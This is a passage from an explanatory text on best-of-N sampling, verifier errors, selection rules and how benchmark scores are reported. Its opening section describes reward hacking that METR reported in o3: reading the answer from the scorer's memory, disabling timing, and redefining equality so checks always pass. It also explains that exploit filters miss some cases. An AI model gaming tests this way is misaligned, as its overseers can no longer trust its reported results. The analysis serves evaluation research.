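### Candidates that attack the test

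Extra tests lower f for ordinary mistakes, but a program that interferes with the scoring may pass any number of them. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, describes several such exploits by OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to write a fast calculation for a graphics chip, o3 produced code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and disabled a step needed to time the work properly. In another run, it redefined the equals sign so that the scorer's comparison of its answer with the correct one always came out true.

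If a fraction e of samples are exploits that always pass, the share of accepted answers that are correct becomes

p t / (p t + (1 − p − e) f + e)

Suppose a developer improves the tests until only 0.5% of ordinary wrong answers pass. If 10% of samples are correct (p = 10%) and all correct answers pass (t = 1), 96% of accepted answers are correct. That share falls to 80% if 2% of samples are exploits that pass the tests. With p at 1%, the same exploits lower the share from 67% to 29%, and rejecting every ordinary wrong answer would raise it only to 33%.

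METR found exploits or attempted exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. The model could see the full scoring code in the second set, which may have made cheating easier. At a constant rate of 0.7%, a hundred runs would have about an even chance of including at least one exploit or attempt. When tests give a score on a scale instead of a pass or fail, one successful exploit may be enough to get the top score. For example, a program that appears to finish instantly will beat any legitimate program on speed.

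A best-of-k result depends on whether the tester removes runs that fool the scorer. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in one run out of 200 and fools the scorer in one out of 20. If the tester counts these exploits as successes, a single run succeeds 5.5% of the time and the best of ten succeeds 43% of the time. If she removes them, the rates are 0.5% and 5%. She has to remove them before choosing the best run, because if she chooses an exploit and then disqualifies it, she may miss an honest success among the other runs.

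METR (2026) reports how much this choice mattered when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that the model completes half the time. It isn't a best-of-k score, but estimating it involves the same problem.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
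| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, and the resulting 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Removing exploits requires finding them, and a single detection method can miss some. METR searched one set of runs from an earlier Claude model for exploits, both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, the transcript reader found two more, and the inspection found one that the reader had missed. A filter for exploits is a verifier with false positives, so someone who resamples until a run passes both the tests and the filter will tend to collect the exploits that get past both. More capable models may not solve this, since *The State of Reward Hacking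 in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds mixed evidence on whether they cheat more or less often.

### Exact checkers

The case for resampling is strongest when wrong answers can't pass the test. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language, come close to this. With f at zero, the formula gives 100% for any model that ever succeeds. A model that proves a theorem once in ten thousand attempts needs about ten thousand draws, but its accepted proof is as reliable as one from a much stronger model. In Brown and colleagues' tests on 130 competition problems written in Lean, Llama 3 models with many attempts solved more than GPT-4o did with one.

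A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement matches what the person meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem that involves subtraction may mean something different from the version on paper. If the assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them. When a flaw like these makes the formal statement easier to prove than the intended theorem, drawing many samples is likely to produce a proof that exploits it. But a person can check the statement once, before sampling starts, and that check covers every proof.

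The proof checker Lean can accept wrong answers if the model also translates the problem into Lean on each attempt, because each sample then has its own statement, which may not match the original problem. If 1% of attempts prove a faithful translation and 5% prove a faulty but easier one, only one in six accepted proofs addresses the right problem. Most tasks have no exact checker, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls perfect, general verifiers a rare exception.

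## Selection rules that trust the top score less

Without an exact checker, a developer has to decide how closely to follow an imperfect score. Drawing fewer samples limits the harm from errors in the score but also misses some good answers. Several research groups have instead changed the selection rule. Some rules pick partly at random, so a high score makes an output more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. Others still pick the output with the top score, but first lower the scores of unusual outputs or stop sampling early.

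### Better odds for high scores

Soft best-of-N begins like best-of-N, with N outputs and a score for each. It then picks one output at random, with probability proportional to

exp(λ × score)

At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance of being selected, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 from Lambert's worked example, λ = 5 gives chances of 63%, 9%, 23% and 5%. The softer rule that helped some of the simulated robots works similarly.

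The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, so Khalaf and colleagues first convert the scores to percentiles. With λ = 10, the highest-scoring samples are then about ten times as likely as in a single draw, however large N gets, whereas best-of-N makes them N times as likely.

Best-of-Poisson instead runs best-of-N with a random N, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and increased by one so that there is always at least one output. This approximates the distribution with the highest possible average score for a given KL divergence from the reference model. That optimum weights every output the model could produce by exp(λ × score), and nobody can compute it because that would mean summing over all possible texts. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's divergence exceeds the optimum's by at most 0.007.

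That ideal concerns only the proxy score, though. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, true quality under Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell as μ increased, as it did under best-of-N as N increased.

### Finding the threshold with true scores

Both rules therefore need a good setting. HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, finds one from a calibration set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, which gives an estimate of r(u), the true quality at percentile u. It then looks for the setting at which a little more selection neither raises nor lowers expected true quality. For best-of-N, this is the N that solves

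∫ r(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

In the earlier example with r(u) = u − u^10, the solution is √10, or about 3.16. HedgeTune rounds it to 3, which was the best N. For soft best-of-N, the right λ makes score and true quality uncorrelated among the outputs the rule returns. If they were still positively correlated, a larger λ would help.

The true scores can come from people or from a stronger judge that costs too much to run on every output. HedgeTune needs them only once, but applies the same setting to every prompt. It also assumes a single turning point, which some scorers don't have.

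Khalaf and colleagues measured how much tuning λ can help, using 60,000 outputs for one summarisation prompt. They treated a reward model's score as true quality and built a faulty proxy from it. The two agreed except among the top scorers, where a higher proxy score meant lower true quality. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N, even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading. Such a small flaw matters because the highest-scoring of 50 samples falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time.

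This test was close to the most favorable possible, because the researchers designed the flaw and used the true scores to choose λ. The advantage was smaller with reward models trained on preference data, where a well-chosen λ reached about the same peak as a well-chosen N.

### How much a given error can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good any selection rule can be when the scorer has a given average error. They define the loss as the difference in expected true quality between the selected output and one from a better model, which may be hypothetical.

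One quantity in their answer is coverage, C, which compares the better model with the reference model. It is the ratio of an output's probability under the better model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the better model's outputs. A low value is good. If the reference model is right 5% of the time, and the better model gives the same right answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one, C is 20.

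The other quantity is ε², the scorer's squared error averaged over ordinary outputs of the reference model. With true quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the loss of best-of-N is at most about

C / N + √(N ε²)

The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to include an output as good as the better model's. The second term rises because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely. If the scorer overrates the outputs whose probability increases most, the average squared error among the selected outputs can be N times as large as among ordinary outputs, and the typical error √N times as large.

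For C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at about 250 samples.

| N | 100 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C / N | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| √(N ε²) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

An ε of 0.01 is very optimistic for a reward model. At ε = 0.1 the sum never drops below 1.1, and a loss can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. It explains why there is a best N but is little use for choosing one.

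Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a loss below roughly √(C ε²), and that best-of-N can't always reach this bound. Even with the best N, its guaranteed loss shrinks only like ε^(2/3). If the scorer's error fell by a factor of 1,000, the best possible guarantee would also fall by a factor of 1,000, but best-of-N's would fall by a factor of only 100. Best-of-N falls short because N must be large enough to find good outputs but small enough to limit the effect of the scorer's errors.

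### Separating the search from the strength of selection

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the second job to a separate setting, β. It works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which max(0, (score − cutoff) / β) averages 1 over the N outputs.
3. Give each output the weight max(0, (score − cutoff) / β).
4. Go through the outputs one by one, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first to be accepted. If none is, return one more output from the model.

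For Lambert's four scores with β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.4, so the outputs that scored 0.7 and 0.5 get weights of 3 and 1, and the other two can't be selected. Above the cutoff, weights grow linearly with the score, not exponentially, and β limits how large they can get. Drawing more outputs gives a better estimate of the cutoff but doesn't make the selection more extreme. With the right β and enough draws, the algorithm's guarantee matches the best possible one up to a constant, but the right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

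Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, drawing from a pool of 20,000 answers per problem. When a small reward model called OASST scored the answers, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, for several language models, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and did not fall. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single draw for one of the language models, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 samples and four scorers.

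| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.1 ± 1.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |

The algorithm clearly beat best-of-N only with OASST, where its result was hardly distinguishable from a single draw, so it did little more than avoid the damage best-of-N caused. On two other sets of questions, the two methods' margins of error overlapped for all four scorers. The comparison also favors the new algorithm, because the researchers used its best β but didn't look for the best N.

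Huang and colleagues offer a reason for the small differences. Best-of-N has the best possible guarantee when the ratio of an output's probability under the better model to its probability under the reference model is never much higher than its average, C. When answers are simply right or wrong, this ratio is the same for every right answer, so a well-chosen N should be enough.

### Judging by win rate

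Block returned to the question with a different co-author and reached a kinder verdict on best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by the win rate, the chance that the selected output is truly better than a random one from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it puts two random outputs in the wrong order. If that happens for a fraction e of pairs, the loss in win rate is at most about

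N e + (what N draws can't reach)

again leaving out constants and logarithms. The second part is the share of the better model's probability that lies beyond N times the reference model's. Sriraman and Block prove that no rule can guarantee much less than best-of-N does with the right N.

The two papers are compatible because they measure output quality and scorer error differently. Expected quality can depend heavily on rare outputs that are far better than the rest, and Huang and colleagues build their worst cases on such outputs. In a win rate, however, an output that beats all others counts the same whether it is slightly or vastly better. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which output wins, so a scorer that ranks outputs perfectly on the wrong scale has a large squared error but no ranking error. With right-or-wrong answers, win rate and accuracy are equivalent,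 and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

Win rate seems a reasonable measure for chat answers, since human comparisons are often the only evidence available. It is a poor measure where a few answers could do serious harm, because a loss from a dangerous answer lowers the win rate no more than a loss from a clumsy one.

The term N e still grows with N, so best-of-N also fails under this measure once N is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy, which is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, is to draw N outputs and pick one at random from the top N/M, where M is a number chosen beforehand. With N = 100 and M = 20, the rule picks at random from the top five. If N is no larger than M, the rule is ordinary best-of-N. Once N exceeds M, more draws only locate the top 1/M of outputs more precisely, and no output becomes more than M times as likely as in a single draw. Accepting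 the first output above a fixed percentile, as in the search problems, has the same effect.

The table compares the rules on the example r(u) = u − u^10, in which quality falls to zero at the top score. It gives each rule's highest average true quality, with percentiles as scores and, for the last three rules, a very large N.

| Rule | Best setting | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 3 | 0.52 |
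| Best-of-Poisson | about four draws on average | 0.50 |
| Soft best-of-N | λ between 3 and 4 | 0.49 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | M = 2 | 0.57 |

The differences are small compared with the quality lost to a bad setting. Best-of-30 averages 0.22, and a random pick from the top tenth only 0.33. The ranking of the rules also depends on the example. If true quality equalled the percentile, best-of-100 would average 0.99 and a random pick from the top half 0.75. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless someone needs a guarantee that more draws won't make the result worse.

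### Marking down unusual outputs

These rules all treat two outputs with the same score alike, even if one is unusual and its score is therefore less reliable.

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* estimates how unusual an output is from the reward model's own workings. As the reward model reads an output, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. A second, smaller network learns to predict the numbers from one layer, using ordinary answers that the language model gave to practice questions. Nobody has to mark these answers as right or wrong. The small network predicts well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones, so its error can serve as a penalty:

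adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

The method selects the output with the highest adjusted score. It adds about as much computation as the original scoring, but it needs access to the reward model's internals, which a commercial provider may not give.

The tests used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and OASST as the reward model. The small network trained only on GSM8K questions. Its training data did not include the other two sets, which contain harder maths problems and a mixture of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

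| Test | Score only, best N | Score only, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, selecting by the adjusted score from 512 samples beat selecting by the plain score at its best N. On the other two sets, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most ordinary answer, which suggests that the reward model contributed very little there for the penalty to preserve.

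It is also unclear what the penalty detects. In one example, the answer with the highest reward among a thousand was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first. The required format was common in the practice answers, so part of the gain may come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a simple program could also do. Some of the design does seem to matter, however. When the small network was trained to predict numbers from a random network instead of the reward model, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method in the same comparison.

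Regularised best-of-N, introduced in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), uses simpler signs of an unusual output. One version subtracts a penalty for outputs that have a low probability under the reference model. Another turns each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning and penalises outputs that are far from the other candidates. This requires comparing every pair, so the computation grows with the square of N. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) added a third version that penalises short answers by subtracting β divided by the output's length. They also tried versions of the first two that pick partly at random and are guaranteed to give the best result under the worst possible scorer errors, provided those errors stay within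 certain limits.

Ichihara and colleagues drew 128 outputs per prompt and compared each rule with best-of-N on three sets of prompts, with each of five reward models as the scorer. They used a sixth reward model as a proxy for true quality, and also to tune each penalty on 1,000 separate prompts. The table gives the lowest and highest win rate against best-of-N over the 15 combinations of prompt set and scorer, where 50% means no difference.

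| Penalty | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from other candidates | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Distance, partly random | 49.5% | 51.2% |
| Short length | 49.9% | 54.8% |
| Low probability | 13.9% | 50.0% |
| Low probability, partly random | 1.4% | 42.3% |

The best win rate, 62.2%, comes from prompts about harmlessness and a scorer whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.09 with true quality. In that case, even a random draw beat best-of-N, with a win rate of 52.7%. With the most accurate scorer, the distance penalty had a win rate of 49.9% on all three sets of prompts, so it helps mainly when the score is close to useless. The length penalty was more consistent, but its gains may partly reflect the judge model's bias toward longer answers.

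The probability penalty did badly even at the lowest strength tested. Language models tend to give short texts a higher probability, so the penalty favors short answers whether or not they are good. The partly random version did worst, despite its guarantee. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the scorers' errors may have exceeded the limits its guarantee depends on, but they didn't measure this.

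### Reading the risk from the scores

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of caution differs from prompt to prompt and can be estimated from the scores. If only a few outputs score near the maximum, strong selection is worth the risk because it is the only way to find them. If many outputs score near the maximum, picking the highest gains little and mostly selects outputs that the scorer has overrated. They call this second case a heavy tail, which is confusing because the term usually means that a few values lie extremely far out.

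Their method rescales the scores so that the maximum possible is 1. It then measures the crowding among the top √N outputs with the Hill estimator, a standard formula for the shape of a tail. The result, κ, sets a number α:

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

Here κ₀ is the median κ over many prompts. Each output then gets the weight

(1 + (α − 1) × score / λ)^(1/(α − 1))

and the method picks one at random according to these weights. As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-N. At α = 2 the weight grows in a straight line with the score. The change between the two is abrupt. With λ = 0.1, a score of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of a score of 0.5 near α = 1, but only 2.5 times at α = 1.5 and 1.7 times at α = 2.

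Hsu and colleagues found that, on maths, multiple-choice and chat prompts with up to 1,024 samples, Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline of best-of-N. But the formula they give for InferenceTimePessimism leaves out the cutoff. Without it, a score of 0.9 gets 1.8 times the weight of a score of 0.5, whatever the setting. If the experiments used that formula, they compared Best-of-Tails with a much weaker rule than the one Huang and colleagues proposed.

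Crowding near the top is also ambiguous, since most answers to an easy prompt may be good and score highly. The Hill estimator is noisy below about 50 samples, so the method suits large batches.

After each new draw, the early-stopping rule in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the lower group has the larger spread, a wrong answer should eventually get the top score, and the rule uses the turnover formula for correct and incorrect scores to estimate how many draws that will take. It stops once the number of draws has passed both that estimate and a minimum of 32, and returns the top-scoring answer so far.

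With a reward model that was especially prone to reward hacking, the rule gave higher accuracy than best-of-N on the problems where accuracy eventually fell, and used far fewer samples. It brought no gain on problems where accuracy kept rising, as expected from a rule that can only stop early.

However, the rule has very little information to work with. If a model is right 1% of the time, 32 samples contain no correct answer in 72% of cases, so the two groups must be something else, such as long and short wrong answers. Even when the groups are real and equal in size, 16 scores determine a standard deviation only to within about 18%, which is too imprecise to tell a turnover at 23 samples from one at 270,000 in the earlier example. The rule also checks after every draw, so a single estimate that happens to be too low is enough to stop it.

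### What each rule has to know in advance

| Rule | What it needs besides the scores | What someone has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | Nothing | λ and N |
| Best-of-Poisson | Nothing | μ |
| HedgeTune | True scores for a calibration set | Nothing for best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson, N for soft best-of-N |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The maximum possible score | β |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | Nothing | M |
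| Caution | Ordinary outputs and the reward model's internals | Weight of the penalty |
| Regularised best-of-N | Probabilities, distances or lengths | Weight of the penalty |
| Best-of-Tails | The maximum possible score and scores for other prompts | λ |
| Early stopping | Nothing | Minimum number of draws |

Only HedgeTune can't run without true scores. Most of the other methods can, but in the experiments their settings were usually chosen using true scores or a stand-in for them. Early stopping comes closest to working without them, because it estimates its own stopping point. Caution and Best-of-Tails identify which outputs or prompts need more care, but not how large the adjustment should be. For caution on GSM8K, the choice among the three largest weights tested made little difference, with final accuracy staying between 79.8% and 81.0%.

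M is the easiest setting to choose without knowing how reliable the scorer is, because it limits the chance of returning a very bad output whatever the scorer. Suppose one output in a thousand would be disastrous. With M = 10, the chance of returning one is at most 1%, even if the scorer ranks all the disastrous outputs at the top. With that scorer, best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time.

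A developer who can get true scores for a few hundred outputs can do better than guess, provided enough of those outputs have top proxy scores. A random sample of 500 outputs contains only about five above the 99th percentile, where best-of-100 gets most of its winners. It would make more sense to score many outputs with the proxy, then use many of the true scores to check those near the top.

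## How the number of attempts and runs shapes a benchmark score

The number of attempts a model gets at each task affects its benchmark score. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. With one attempt, it scores 30% on this task on average. With five attempts, it can score anywhere from 0.2% to 83%, depending on how the tester combines the results.

### Five ways to combine the attempts

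| Measure | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | Who it is relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over attempts | 30% | 30% | A user who takes the first answer |
| pass@k (at least one correct) | 83% | 99.99% | A user who can reliably recognize a correct answer |
| Majority vote, wrong answers all the same | 16% | 2% | A user with short answers to compare and no way to check them |
| Majority vote, wrong answers all different | 54% | 99.8% | The same user |
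| Best of k, chosen by an imperfect test | 64% | 68% | A programmer who relies on unit tests |
| All k correct | 0.2% | almost 0% | A company that automates a task without checking the results |

The mean estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Extra attempts make it more precise but don't raise it.

For a task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It is the right measure when a proof checker or similar tool can pick out the correct attempt. Otherwise it is only an upper limit on the success rate after selection, which may be far lower, as it was on the maths problems in Brown and colleagues' study.

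Testers usually estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. If n attempts include c correct ones, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain no correct attempt. Ten attempts can form 252 groups of five. If three of the ten are correct, 21 groups contain no correct attempt, and the estimate is 92%. With two correct attempts it is 78%, and with one it is 50%. Over everything that ten attempts at this task might produce, the estimates average exactly 83%, so the estimator is unbiased. Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a figure that is too low on average. For five attempts and k = 5, this shortcut averages only 69%.

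The result of a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the model keeps making the same mistake, more attempts make the vote worse. If its mistakes all differ, two correct answers are enough to win. The number of answers in the vote also matters, and it can change between releases. On AIME, a maths competition for school students, OpenAI reported a vote over 64 answers for its o1 model and over 8 for o3.

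The best-of-k row assumes a test that passes every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones. Accuracy can't exceed 68%, the share of passing answers that are correct, however many attempts the model gets. For research tasks with a graded result, METR uses score@k, the best score from k runs. This is a fair measure if whoever picks the run can measure its quality accurately.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which testers sometimes call pass^k. It falls quickly as k grows, even for good models. A model that handles 99% of invoices correctly gets 25 in a row right only about 78% of the time.

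A benchmark averages these measures over many tasks, and the average doesn't show how the successes are spread. A model that solves every task 30% of the time has a pass@5 of 83% but succeeds on all five attempts only about 0.2% of the time. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both figures are 30%.

Two of OpenAI's recent launch results show how much the number of attempts matters. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test of finding figures in spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This score may understate the model's accuracy on a single attempt. If attempts are independent, that accuracy could be anything from 62.5% (if it always or never gets a given question right) to 91% (if all the questions are equally hard for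 it). Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering tasks within four attempts. By the same reasoning, this score may overstate the model's accuracy on a single attempt, which could be as low as 70%.

### Rare failures and many users

In safety tests, the formula for pass@k gives the chance of at least one harmful answer. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of requests, that chance over k requests is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A service that handles a million such requests will produce ten harmful answers on average and will almost certainly produce at least one.

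A clean test still sets a limit on p. The highest failure rate that fits n clean trials at the usual 95% confidence level is the one at which a clean result would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives

p ≤ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 trials, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 per million requests. To show with the same confidence that a million requests have less than a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer, a developer would need about 58 million trials without one.

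The bound fails if the tester chooses which results to report. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a batch of 1,000 trials has no failures 5% of the time. A tester who runs ten batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and she could publish that batch alone.

Few developers can run 58 million trials, so it would help to learn more from each request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Two requests may both fail to get a harmful answer when someone tries them once, though one would succeed once in a hundred tries and the other once in a million. If n users each send one request, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

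1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in a small test. They then fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of requests with higher scores, and extend the line to rarer requests.

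On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the riskiest one by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred succeeds once in a million tries, and the riskiest in a thousand succeeds once in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest request in 10,000 will succeed about once in 465 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

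Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, using 100,000 generated requests for instructions to make each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Sampling enough answers would have taken a great deal of compute, so they mostly used the model's token probabilities to compute the probability of one specific harmful text, or of a key word in it.

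They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

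The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as real users' requests, and that attackers don't learn from failed attempts. A determined attacker would probably find riskier requests than the forecast allows for. The fit is also sensitive to chance because it uses only ten points. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a sampling method that could give more accurate elicitation probabilities for such forecasts.

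### Choosing the setup after seeing the scores

If a developer tries several ways of running a test and publishes the score from one without mentioning the others, readers can't take that selection into account as they could the five attempts behind a score labelled pass@5.

A developer can look for a better score at nearly every step of an evaluation. It can change the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator), the prompt's wording or the temperature. It can also change the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers. It can then leave out some tasks or switch to another benchmark. Many of these changes are reasonable in themselves, but choosing among them by their effect on the final score inflates that score.

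If equivalent runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten scores about 3 points too high on average. Combining several kinds of choice quickly increases the number of runs to select from. Five prompts, four seeds and three harnesses give 60 combinations, and if all were equivalent, the best would average about 4.6 points too high.

The effect of a prompt can be hard to distinguish from noise. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested one of OpenAI's open models with several prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and runs with the same implementation varied about as much. A developer who published the 80% score would have had little reason to think the prompt behind it was better than the one that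 scored 74%.

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If users can run the model with the better harness, the higher score reflects performance they can get, but they need to know which harness was used. A rival model tested with a worse harness may also look weaker than it is.

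A developer can also increase its lead through the settings it chooses for competitors. In 2024, according to Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o had been prompted to reason step by step, but the other models in the comparison had not. Without that prompt, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

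The same announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3, and Chan suspects that GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the missing ones. Leaving out results can make one model look better when it isn't. Suppose two models are equally good on all ten benchmarks, and chance varies the gap between their scores on each one with a standard deviation of 2 points. On the six benchmarks most favorable to one model, that model would lead by an average of 1.2 points.

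When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI ran Astra at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" but compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which Fable used a fallback model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's launch charts as somewhat selected and sees no good reason to run Fable at its most expensive setting.

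Developers who describe their methods may still change them between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, then used all 500 for Claude 4 but removed a planning tool. It averaged scores over 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7, and it also turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6. Google averaged scores over 10 trials for Gemini 3.

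These changes don't all have the same effect. Going from 5 trials to 25 makes an average more precise without raising it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the average falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Turning on reasoning changes what the score measures, and leaving out tasks can too. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI used only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks until it stopped reporting the benchmark. Epoch AI attributes this to technical problems with running the others, at least for o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on the model's results on the missing 23.

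### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the setup, even when the setup is disclosed. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark.

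*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

The score depends on both how many games a model solves and how efficiently it solves them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the ratio of the actions a skilled human player needed to the actions the model needed, squared, up to a maximum of 1. A model that solved every level with 20% more actions than the human would score 69%. Astra's lower score may partly reflect wasted moves rather than unsolved games.

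In ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the choice of setup affected the score much more than picking the best run did. With the adapted setup, the model scored 98.4% to 98.6% at medium, "xhigh" and maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% at high effort, which became the headline figure. Picking the best effort level therefore added at most 1.5 points. The best score with the standard setup was 62.7%, 37 points below the headline figure.

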